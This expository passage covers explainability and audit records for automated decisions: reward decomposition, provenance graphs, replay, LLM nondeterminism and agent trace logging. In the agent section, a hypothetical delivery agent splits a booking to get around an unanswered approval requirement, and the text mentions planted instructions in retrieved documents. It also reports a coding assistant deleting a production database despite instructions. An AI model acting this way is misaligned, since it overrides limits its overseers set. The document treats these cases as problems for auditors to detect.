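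Separate estimates also revealed problems that a single total would have hidden. In a simulated moon landing, the real objective, avoiding a crash, hardly influenced the agent's decisions. The agent responded mostly to *shaping rewards*, which are extra points that designers add to speed up learning, in this case for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. A record of only the official objectives would have left out the main influence on the agent's choices. In another case, the HRA agent had large positive estimates for rewards that could only be negative. The researchers traced the error to the numerical method that adjusted the network.

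*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) extended the technique to learning systems in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. This version performed about as well as the original, and the paper added a measure of how much each reward affects decisions. The technique still doesn't show when an outcome is expected, so an estimate of 0.4 collisions could refer to the first corridor or to the ward door. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this by explaining an action through a sequence of expected future outcomes.

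If a system's reward function returns only a single number, someone has to split that number into parts before the trade-off can be explained. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the function's code and asks for a version that returns the parts, with a short name for each. The parts should add up to the original reward, but that is a weak test because splitting every reward into two equal halves would pass it without explaining anything. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) therefore looks for parts that an agent can obtain independently of one another.

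Training on the parts separately can also reduce performance somewhat. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) derives an upper limit on this reduction for one method of fine-tuning models that handle images and text. The limit is small when the parts vary independently, when there are few of them, or when training compares many sampled answers at a time.

### What engineers and novices make of decomposed rewards

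Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, built reward decomposition into a dashboard called XRL-DINE. It shows how much each objective contributes to each possible action and flags moments when one objective alone would have favoured a different action. They tried it on a simulated web service that can add or remove servers and turn optional content up or down. In this simulation, user satisfaction has a weight of 4, revenue 2 and running costs 1.

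At one point the software neither added nor removed a server. Adding one was better for revenue, and removing one was better for running costs. User satisfaction contributed most to the decision to do nothing, but that option beat adding a server only because of a small contribution from running costs. A log that named only the dominant objective would have misrepresented the reason for the decision.

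Metzger and colleagues then gave 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers, eight questions to answer with the dashboard. On average they got 76% right, compared with 21% for random guessing, and a third got all eight right. They scored lowest, at 72%, on questions about why the software took one action rather than another, the kind a trade-off explanation is meant to answer. Only 22 participants correctly answered all the control questions about the introductory material, and they scored 82%.

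The study had no comparison group, because the researchers thought people without the tool could only guess. But the dashboard also plotted the system's state, actions and rewards over time, and some participants may have worked out answers from those plots. A group with the same plots but without separate values for each objective would have shown how much the decomposition added.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared explanations by showing 124 people with no training in AI an agent making 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw bars for six types of expected reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants then described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group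 that saw neither, but the two groups that saw the bars, pooled together, also did better than the other two. The bars seem to help, but non-experts may also need to see what the numbers refer to in the scene.

### Provenance graphs

Explaining the 14:03 trip requires following references from the decision record to C-118 and then to the nurse. An investigator can do this by hand for one trip, but the hospital needs software to do it for thousands. A *provenance graph* stores the links in a form that software can follow.

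*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, is the usual model for such graphs. It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a data file, a set of weights or a decision. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. Labelled links join the nodes. The main ones include *used*, *wasGeneratedBy*, *wasDerivedFrom* and *wasAssociatedWith*, according to the documentation of prov, a Python library for the model.

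In the robot's graph, a *wasGeneratedBy* link runs from the decision to the planning activity at 14:03, and a *used* link runs from that activity to the weights in C-118. Another *wasGeneratedBy* link runs from the weights to the change of mode at 14:02, and a *wasAssociatedWith* link runs from that change to the nurse. A query can start at the decision, follow the links back to any entity marked as weights, and continue to the person responsible. A sentence template then turns the results into text: "The planner used a time weight of 2, which the nurse in charge set at 14:02."

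The loan study by Huynh and colleagues tested which explanations this approach can generate. The researchers worked with staff from the regulator to identify 13 types of explanation that people might want, and their demonstrator could generate eight. The researchers left out three about fairness and bias because there were no agreed definitions. Two others, on how the company chose its procedures and how often it checked them, needed records of human work outside the software. The demonstrator could tell the rejected applicant that a person had reviewed the case and which documents that person used. However, the graph contains no reason for overruling the model, and the researchers say it is unclear how to establish whether a human review was meaningful.

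The same team then began a larger project, PLEAD (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions). *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes its credit-card case, developed with a credit reference agency, in which a bank must explain why it rejected an application. The engineers start with the sentences the applicant should receive and work back to the data required for them. They then write templates for the graph, with blanks that the bank's software fills in from its logs as it runs. Queries retrieve the relevant records, and a rule-based program writes the text. The team chose rules over generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and not misleading.

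In one example, a query finds every credit record from which the decision derives. The applicant then receives a sentence saying that their salary and a late payment affected their credit score, with a reference number for each record. The applicant could use this to spot a late payment that never happened. But the query only follows links and does not measure how far a record moved the score, or in which direction. The loan study acknowledged that a graph can show that data entered the pipeline without showing that it influenced the result.

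The credit-card case needed 34 sentences and about 30 person-days, which included some work on the underlying tools. A second case, on school admissions, needed 12 sentences and about three person-days, or roughly two hours a sentence. These figures are probably low for a real bank because the engineers were among the paper's authors, the decisions were simulated, and the estimate excludes the work of connecting the service to live software. Twelve staff from the agency and a school admissions team gave very positive feedback, but applicants were not asked for theirs.

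The engineers revised their work 13 times, in some cases because a sentence needed data the graph had not captured. An organisation that drafts its explanations before finalising its logs can find such gaps while they are still easy to fix, rather than after a disputed decision, when it is too late to record the missing data.

### Objectives that do not simply add up

The threshold of 4/3 exists because the robot's cost is a weighted sum, which Sukkerd and colleagues' method also assumes. Suppose instead that the hospital considers collisions worse near patients' rooms. It multiplies each route's expected collisions by its number of private areas and a weight of 10, then adds one point per minute. Route A then costs 5 + 8 = 13 and route B costs 8 + 1 = 9. The term combining collisions and privacy is seven points higher for A, and there is no single correct way to divide those points between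 the two. If a program first replaces A's collision figure with B's, the term falls from 8 to 2, so collisions account for six points and privacy for one. If it replaces the number of private areas first, the term falls from 8 to 4, so privacy accounts for four points and collisions for three. The record needs the formula and the raw figures, and any explanation that divides up the total should include the method used.

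Even with a plain weighted sum, some options may have no threshold. Suppose a fourth route takes 11 minutes, with 0.09 expected collisions and one private area. It is non-dominated because each of the other routes is worse on at least one measure. Yet no set of positive weights would make the robot choose it, because either B or C would always have a lower weighted sum. If someone asks what priorities would have made the robot choose this route, the correct answer is that no weights would have, although constraints on time and collisions could have.

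Other systems rank their objectives strictly, so that the second counts only when options tie on the first. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the robot takes route C no matter how urgently a ward needs blood. The explanation should name the highest-ranked objective on which the options differ and state that the lower-ranked ones did not affect the choice. It shouldn't suggest that the robot weighed the extra minutes against the risk of collision.

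The choice then depends on what counts as a tie. If the robot treats collision figures within 0.05 of the lowest as equal, it still chooses C. If the tolerance is 0.1, B ties with C, and the robot chooses B because it is faster. Changing the tolerance can therefore alter the robot's choice, just as changing a weight can, so it needs its own change record.

### Networks without separate objective values

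A neural network may choose a route directly from sensor readings, without calculating separate figures for time, collisions or privacy. The decision record can still include the inputs, version, options and outcome, but it has no values to compare across objectives.

A common way to explain a decision is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, measures how the model's predictions change, and uses those changes to estimate each input's influence. Engineers can apply LIME after a decision has been made, without knowing how the model works internally.

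LIME's results can mislead. *AI Trust in business processes* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a bank will approve a loan, using the steps in the process as well as the applicant's details. LIME attributes a rejection to the application going to a skilled agent. Anyone who knows the process would see that the loan amount or credit score led to that step, because large requests from people with low credit scores are the most likely to reach a skilled agent. An applicant who read the attribution might blame the agent. LIME's altered copies make this worse because they can include combinations that the bank would rarely see, such as a small loan to a reliable borrower that went to a skilled agent.

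A defender of LIME could argue that it described the model correctly. The model may well rely on the skilled-agent step, which an engineer would want to know, and the mistake is to treat this as a fact about the bank. *AI Trust in business processes* proposes adding knowledge of the process to attribution rather than rejecting it. Attributions could also fill a gap in provenance graphs. Huynh and colleagues suggest calculating each input's contribution to find out whether data that entered the pipeline had any effect.

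The strategy-game experiment offers some further support, since saliency maps are a form of attribution and the best-performing group had them. But that agent estimated each type of reward separately, and the researchers made a set of maps for each type, so viewers could see, for example, which objects affected the expected damage to allies. Without separate estimates, an attribution for the hospital's network might show that the blood request pushed it towards route A, but it would not show how many minutes the network treats as equal to a collision.

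Designers can often avoid the difficulty by training the network with separate estimates from the start, with little loss of performance if MacGlashan and colleagues' result holds more widely. For an existing network, the hospital can at least log its own figures for each route beside the network's choice. Whenever the network chooses route A over route B, it acts as if three minutes were worth more than 0.3 collisions and one private area together. A few hundred logged choices would give a fair estimate of the trade-off its behaviour implies, even if nothing inside the network corresponds to a weight.

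## Replaying past decisions and testing alternatives

Anyone can check the arithmetic in the decision record for the 14:03 trip by hand. Most systems are too complicated for that, so an investigator has to run the software again. *Replay* means running a past decision again from its record. If nothing is changed, the replay tests whether the record is complete and accurate. Investigators can also alter one element to see what difference it made.

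### What has to stay fixed

Engineers developed replay to find faults in programs that failed only now and then. *Execution replay and debugging*, a survey from 2000, describes recording one run and using the recording to control the next. The second run must receive the same keyboard and file input and the same results from the operating system, including the time of day. Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003), in *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, replayed the control system of a full-scale industrial robot. The technique was therefore practical for large machines long before anyone applied it to language models.

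To replay the decision about the 14:03 trip, the hospital needs planner 5.2, the software libraries it used, the weights from C-118, and the route figures as they stood at 14:00. A link to the live table would not be enough, because the table changes as corridor conditions change. If the planner contained a trained model, the hospital would also need that exact model file. The replay must also use the original time. Urgent mode expired at 15:02, so a replay at 16:00 that read the current time would use the ordinary weights and choose route B. The planner also relied on a report that all doors were open, and the replay has to use that report instead of checking the doors again.

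To replay a decision that involved a random choice, engineers need the *seed*, the starting number from which a program generates a fixed sequence of apparently random ones. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learned which news stories to show on the MSN homepage. The system derived a new seed for each decision from that decision's identifier, so engineers could replay one decision without replaying all the earlier ones. It also recorded which version of its learned policy made each decision and the order in which the learning program had processed events.

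Saved records are useful for replaying a decision only if an auditor can find the evidence in them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave a language model 44 records of AI agents developing trading strategies and asked it to retrieve the evidence for a replay. All 44 runs replayed when the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, but none did when the same files were in no particular order. The model had a limited number of lookups, so an auditor with more lookups might have been able to replay some of the disorganised records.

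### Recorded replies and live ones

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the software calls outside services again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives frozen replies. If a live rerun gives a different result, the cause may be either the software or the services.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that runs language-model agents and stores each reply from a model or tool under a *hash* of the request, which is a short code computed from the request's full contents. During a replay, a request with the same hash gets the stored reply, so the system makes no new call. The agent's code may not read the clock or generate random numbers directly, because those values would differ during a replay.

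Reusing the recorded model replies makes the replay exact even if the model's output varies. A match confirms that the surrounding software does the same thing when it receives those replies, but not that the model would give them again or that it gave them in the first place.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If a replay differs from the original run, the investigator should look for the first difference, since it may have caused the later ones. Nakajima's strict mode compares old and new events one by one and stops at the first mismatch. Agarwal and colleagues diagnosed several failures just by finding where the replay diverged from the live run. In one example, this revealed that the system had dropped data.

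When a replay doesn't match the record, the robot's route costs would often indicate why. If a replay of the 14:03 trip gives 11 for route A and 10 for route B, it has loaded the ordinary weights. If it gives 19 for A instead of 16, while B and C match, it has probably read a later collision figure of 0.7 instead of the recorded 0.4. If the inputs, weights and planner version match but the costs still differ, the hospital can restore the old libraries, operating system and processor one at a time until the mismatch disappears.

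Whether two runs match depends on what the investigator compares. Khatchadourian examined AI agents that had repeated the same made-up financial tasks several times. On 50 cases of faulty data, one agent reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but used the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In every run it quarantined one record with a negative price, but the log shows a call to a human only in the first run. More runs are also more likely to reveal a difference. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer in every run in 73% of three-run tests, but in only 43% of eight-run tests.

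### Why a language model can answer the same question differently

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs, but in practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

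The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and it then generates the rest of its output from different text.

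Thinking Machines Lab found that the order usually changes because of the *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together. The software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. People often blame graphics processors (GPUs) instead, because they do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable sequence, but a typical model gives exactly the same result when the server's whole workload is the same. A complete log of one user's request would therefore still omit the batch size, which can affect the answer.

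Hardware also has an effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in 12 setups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the standard deviation across the setups was about 9 percentage points for one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. For the two models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation in accuracy was under 2 points, probably because rounding has fewer chances to change a shorter answer. Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation on these problems but doubles the memory a model needs, so the researchers suggest storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. *TOPLOC* (2025) adds another cause, the version of CUDA, which is the software that runs programs on Nvidia's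 GPUs. A decision record should include the CUDA version along with the GPU model.

### Making models repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is to split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then matched, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, added the method within weeks. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the average slowdown fell to about 34%, and a prompt that had produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials now produced only one. Users can also set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero.

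Later tests found gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines deterministic inference. If the model and setup are fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices must produce candidate-token scores that match bit for bit at every position both runs reach. The researchers tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, in four configurations. With a Llama model, three of the four passed every comparison. With a Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons of every type, including those where the server reused work from an earlier request. The test is strict, because a small difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged. The researchers' own engine, which comes with a computer-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the other programs' normal modes.

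Making output repeatable also takes less extra time than it used to. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on SGLang altered its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their system keeps the fast routines for adding numbers and fixes only the values that decide which routine runs. On two large models it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape, and *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly, then checks it and redoes any part that fails.

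These methods help an investigator only if the system used them when it made the original decision. A deterministic mode switched on only for the replay makes the results repeatable, but the replay may keep producing an answer that the live system never gave.

An organisation that rents a model over the internet may not control any of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers can replace a model without changing its name, although OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" with its replies to help users notice changes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, want firms to record the model version, prompt and settings so they can trace a mismatch to its cause. Their survey ranks ten kinds of evidence by how often studies of AI trading agents record them, and rerunning a decision on identical inputs comes last.

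### Did the facts change, or the priorities?

On the robot's second trip under C-118, route B's expected collisions had risen from 0.1 to 0.15. The robot took route A, although it would have taken B an hour earlier. The nurse might attribute the change to crowding on route B, and the visitor might attribute it to urgent mode. The hospital can determine what changed the choice by replaying the decision with each combination of weights and figures.

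| Weights | Figures | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 11 | 10 | 12.2 | B |
| Old | New | 11 | 10.5 | 12.2 | B |
| New | Old | 16 | 18 | 24.2 | A |
| New | New | 16 | 18.5 | 24.2 | A |

The robot switched from route B to route A because its weights changed. It would still have taken B with the old weights despite the crowding, and it would have taken A with the new weights even without the crowding.

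The answer is not always so clear. If urgent mode had raised the time weight only to 1.3, B would have stayed ahead on the old figures, by 12.4 to 12.5, and fallen behind on the new ones, by 12.9 to 12.5. Both changes would then have been needed to change the robot's choice. If B's expected collisions had risen to 0.3, either change would have been enough by itself. An investigator who ran only one of the mixed combinations could miss that both changes were needed, or that either was enough.

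The test also requires the record to keep facts separate from priorities. If someone decides to count near misses as collisions, the figures change because of a human decision, which belongs in a change record. If a language model makes the choice, one run of each combination proves little, because the choice might vary between runs even with the same inputs. The hospital would have to run each combination many times and compare how often the model picks each route.

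### What replay cannot show

These replays show which route the robot would have chosen, but not whether the visitor would have avoided the bump. On route B the robot would have met other people, and the log contains nothing about them.

According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), replay can reveal an outcome only if the investigator knows every causal link between the altered element and the result. Replay works for a program that labels photographs, because the correct labels stay the same whichever program guesses them. It didn't work for the system that placed advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing, because nobody could calculate whether a user would have clicked on an advertisement they were never shown.

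Newer tools have the same limitation. Nakajima's system can branch an agent's run at any step, reuse everything before that step and continue with one setting changed. After that step, though, the agent makes new calls and receives new replies. Replies recorded in the original run cannot replace the new ones if, as Khatchadourian notes, the agent makes different calls.

Looking instead at the average outcome of other trips on the same route can be misleading. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a classic comparison of two kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall because doctors used it mostly on patients with small stones, who were easier to treat.

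### Estimating outcomes from logged probabilities

The same thing can happen to a robot that chooses its route partly at random. Suppose it makes 1,000 trips, half in busy hours and half in quiet ones, and a trip succeeds if the robot arrives on time without a collision. In busy hours it takes route A with probability 0.9, and 225 of those 450 trips succeed. In quiet hours it takes A with probability 0.1, and 45 of those 50 trips succeed. The overall success rate on A is 270 out of 500, or 54%. Most of the trips on A were in busy hours, so this rate is a poor guide to what would have happened if the robot had always taken A.

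The usual correction is the *inverse-propensity estimator*, which gives more weight to choices that were unlikely when the system made them:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\; r_t}{p_t}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy to be evaluated, such as "always take A", and $N$ is the number of logged decisions. For decision $t$, $x_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action the system took, $r_t$ is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $p_t$ is the system's probability of choosing that action. The term in curly brackets is 1 if the policy would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise.

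In busy hours, each success on A counts as 1/0.9 successes, which gives a total of 250. In quiet hours, each counts as 10 successes, which gives 450. The estimate is therefore 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. A direct check gives the same result, since A succeeded on 50% of busy trips and 90% of quiet ones, and the two periods were equally common, so the average is 70%. The direct check works only when there are a few groups with plenty of trips in each, but the estimator can handle thousands of situations. Analysts can also use it to evaluate many untried policies from one log.

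The formula assumes that the system had some chance of taking the action in every situation that matters. If the robot had never taken corridor A in quiet hours, the formula would give 25%, as though all those trips had failed, and the error would not be visible in the result. The formula also assumes that no unrecorded cause affects both the choice and the result. If porters sent the robot down A whenever they saw that the corridor was clear, while the log still showed the usual probabilities, A would look safer than it is.

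Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate can be imprecise. A single quiet-hour success changes it by one percentage point. If the trips are independent, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 57% to 83%. If the robot took A in quiet hours with a probability of only 0.01, the standard error would be about 21 points. Bottou and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping the few cases with the largest weights and calculating how much those cases could change the estimate. Dropping too many leaves little information. If the hospital dropped all its quiet-hour trips, it would know only that the rate lies between 25% and 75%.

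The method fails completely on a deterministic system such as the original hospital robot, which gives every route but the lowest-cost one a probability of 0. Its logs contain no evidence about how route B would have turned out in the situations where it took route A, no matter how many trips they cover. Someone has to add randomness before the trips are logged. On MSN, the Decision Service picked a story at random for 33% of its decisions, which at worst lost some clicks. A hospital could hardly justify sending a robot at random down a corridor with four times the collision risk, but it could randomise between safe routes with nearly equal costs.

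Even a precise estimate is an average. It might show that taking B in busy hours would reduce collisions by a third, but the visitor still wouldn't know whether the 14:03 trip would have gone better.

### The logging errors that the Decision Service prevented

The estimator needs the probability that the system assigned to its chosen action at the time of the decision. The Decision Service therefore logged the situation, action and probability at that moment and attached the result later. On MSN, it waited ten minutes before passing each record to the learning program, so that stories with quick clicks would not gain an advantage.

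Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from several logging errors they had encountered by adding them to a day of MSN data. For each error, they trained a policy on the faulty data and compared its estimated performance with its performance on separate test data. With correct data, the two figures were always within 5% of each other.

| Error in the log | Gap between the two figures |
|---|---|
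| Some stories' clicks arrive before others' | 1.3 times |
| Editors override 10% of choices, and the log pairs their choice with the software's probability | 3.0 times |
| The chosen action appears in the description of the situation | 8.7 times |
| A fifth of browsing histories differ from those used for the decision | 1.2 times |
| User details are available for learning but missing when the system decides | 2.4 times |

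The override error could easily happen in a hospital if the planner picks A and a nurse then sends the robot down B, because the planner's probability applies only to its own choice.

Calculating the probability afterwards is a poor substitute for logging it, particularly with a language model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely change. When Xin and colleagues recalculated the token probabilities for text a model had already written, between 1% and 48% of them matched the originals exactly, depending on the setup. Such differences may hardly affect an average over thousands of decisions, but they would prevent an auditor from checking a single logged probability by recalculating it.

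Estimates from old logs also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data. It earned 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many the day after. Corridors probably change more slowly than the news, but trips from before the porters began leaving trolleys on route A would be little help in estimating its safety afterwards.

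## Records of language-model agents

The hospital robot's priorities are three numbers in a file, so a change record can show what they were at 14:03. A *language-model agent* has no such file. It is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing tools, such as a search or a booking form, and using the results to decide what to do next. Its priorities come from at least four places. Training gives the model general habits, such as how readily it asks for permission. The *system prompt*, standing instructions from the organisation that runs the agent, adds aims and limits. The user's request and any text the agent retrieves while it works add more.

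None of this includes a number for how many minutes of delay an approval is worth. The model makes that trade-off each time based on the wording it is given. Changing a system prompt from "deliver on time where possible" to "always deliver on time" could therefore shift the agent's priorities as much as doubling a weight, so it also needs a change record. A new version of the model needs one too, even if the hospital can't find out what the new training changed.

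Retrieved text is harder to control, because its author may have no authority over the agent. A document can contain an instruction, planted or accidental, that the agent follows. Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that the agent still carries out the resulting actions under its user's permission. Each step can look properly authorised, so the hospital needs to keep the text the agent read as well as a list of what it did.

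### One task, step by step

Suppose the hospital uses an agent to arrange deliveries between its two sites. Its system prompt requires it to meet deadlines and to get the duty manager's approval for any van booking above £200. One afternoon these two requirements conflict.

| Time | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | A nurse asks for two infusion pumps from the other site by 15:00 | The nurse's exact words; versions of the model and system prompt; the tools on offer |
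| 14:21 | The agent looks up the hospital's transport policy | The passage it received and the version of the document |
| 14:22 | It tries to book a van for £240, and the booking tool refuses | The tool, its arguments, the refusal and the rule behind it |
| 14:23 | It asks the duty manager for approval | The wording of the request and whether the manager opened it |
| 14:28 | Nobody has replied, and it abandons the plan to wait | The unanswered request; the rejected plan and any reason the agent wrote down |
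| 14:29 | It passes the job to a second agent, with an instruction to use two vans | Both agents' identities; the full wording of the task; the permissions passed on |
| 14:30 | The second agent books two vans at £120 each | Arguments, results and a link back to the nurse's request |
| 14:55 | The pumps arrive | Arrival time and total cost |

The agent went without approval to meet the deadline. A log of only successful actions would show two bookings under the limit and an on-time delivery. An investigator also needs the refusal, the unanswered request and the instruction to use two vans to see that the agent worked around the limit. Whether it broke the rule depends on the rule's wording. Two bookings of £120 comply with a limit on "any van booking" but not with one on "any delivery", so the hospital needs to know which version of the prompt the agent was using.

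Missing steps can also count unfairly against an agent. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft and that a person approved a modified one. An auditor who sees only the query and the email can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or bypassed the check. Current tools most often leave out retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs between agents.

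*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a logging pattern in which the software writes an entry before each action, another after it, and another if it fails, and links them to the request that started the work. If a booking tool crashed at 14:22, the log would still contain the attempt. Without such entries, a log with no approval in it could mean that nobody approved the booking or that the software never records approvals. An entry reading "approval requested 14:23, no reply by 14:28" would make clear which had happened.

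An agent should not write its own log entries. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design in which messages between agents, tools and people pass through a separate software layer that checks them against the rules and produces the audit events. This layer also matters because the applications can change their own structure while running, within set limits, so the log also needs to record which agents took part.

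### Whose request was the agent carrying out?

At 14:29 one agent gave work to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging, at each hand-off, the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. Its sample record has fields for the task number and the skill used, but none for the task description. Such a record would show the hospital that the first agent had passed on a booking job, but not the instruction to use two vans.

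A log is also harder to interpret when an agent works for several people at once. Suppose a pharmacist had asked for a delivery from the other site that same afternoon. The log shows two bookings at £120. The agent may have split the nurse's order to stay under the limit, or it may have booked one van for each request, which would be normal.

Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, prove a general version of this. They define a *delegation* as a lasting permission that a person or service gives to an agent. If no field in the log records which delegation an event belongs to, then at least two different assignments of events to delegations fit the same log, because relabelling the events changes nothing in it. Software therefore has to attach the delegation's identifier when the action happens. The paper's worked example doesn't demonstrate the result, because the two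 groupings it compares are the same, but the proof doesn't depend on the example.

Mishra and Sharad would do this in a gateway between the agents and their tools. They argue that an ordinary session number isn't enough. A retry may open a new session, a second agent usually runs in its own, and a flat number doesn't show that the second agent got its permission from the first. The log also needs to distinguish "no delegation" from "data missing". The hospital could then look up everything that any agent did on the nurse's behalf. It would not learn whether the agent intended to evade the limit, and the researchers don't claim that it would.

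Few organisations seem to be close to this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper infers that accountability is absent from about three-quarters of deployments, but this overstates the result, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine out of ten environments also falls outside the 28%.

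### What current trace formats keep

Engineers usually store an agent's run as a *trace*, a tree of timed steps called spans, each with named fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, is developing standard names for generative-AI spans and fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a span for running an agent to include the type of operation and the model's provider. The span must also include the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier and the requested model when these are available. The system prompt, the model's input and output messages and the definitions of its tools are optional and off by default. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advise against storing tool definitions by default because they can be large.

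For the infusion pumps, a default trace would identify the agent and the model and might count the tokens, but it would omit the nurse's words and the instruction to seek approval. Switching on the optional fields would add both, but there would still be no standard field for the duty manager's decision. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a company newsletter, notes that the conventions have fields for a tool's arguments and results but none for whether a policy permitted the call or a person approved it. Its explanation, which is likely right, is that the designers had in mind a developer looking for bugs. Organisations can add their own fields, but an outside auditor would then have to learn each organisation's vocabulary.

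The standard vocabulary is still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative-AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, and reports that they still had "Development" status in May 2026. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry's guidance is for existing software to keep using its old version by default, so two services in the same hospital could store the same fact under different names, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other. Each record should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows. According to TrueFoundry, the conventions now have their own repository, still under development, and cover planning as an operation. A planning span would be a suitable place to record the plan that the agent abandoned at 14:28.

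*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) compares six formats by running one sample trace from each through the same program. The program looks for seven things: the inputs, the policy behind the decision, the operator's identity, the authorisation, the model's reasoning, the action, and the state afterwards.

| Format | Fully recovered, out of 7 | Missing or incomplete, apart from reasoning |
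|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | 6 | None |
| OpenAI Agents | 6 | None |
| LangSmith | 5 | State afterwards |
| Anthropic Claude tool use | 5 | Policy |
| OpenTelemetry, as used by Google Vertex | 3 | Policy, authorisation, state afterwards |
| Model Context Protocol | 2 | Policy, operator's identity; inputs and state afterwards in part |

Every sample allowed the action to be fully recovered, but none allowed this for the model's reasoning. This is weak evidence about the products because the samples were hand-made illustrations that came with the program, which Solozobov also wrote, and a different configuration might have filled some gaps. The result for reasoning also follows partly from the scoring, which treats a model's deliberation as opaque because outsiders cannot inspect it.

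Solozobov also applied the program to public reports of an incident in July 2025, when a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to make such changes. The reports establish what the assistant did, but not who had authorised it to act on that database or which policy applied.

Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 recommends considerably more than these formats require. It defines an agent's auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Under this guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it, and give users a way to inspect what the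 agent did for them. The organisation using the agent should adapt the logging to its own setting, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

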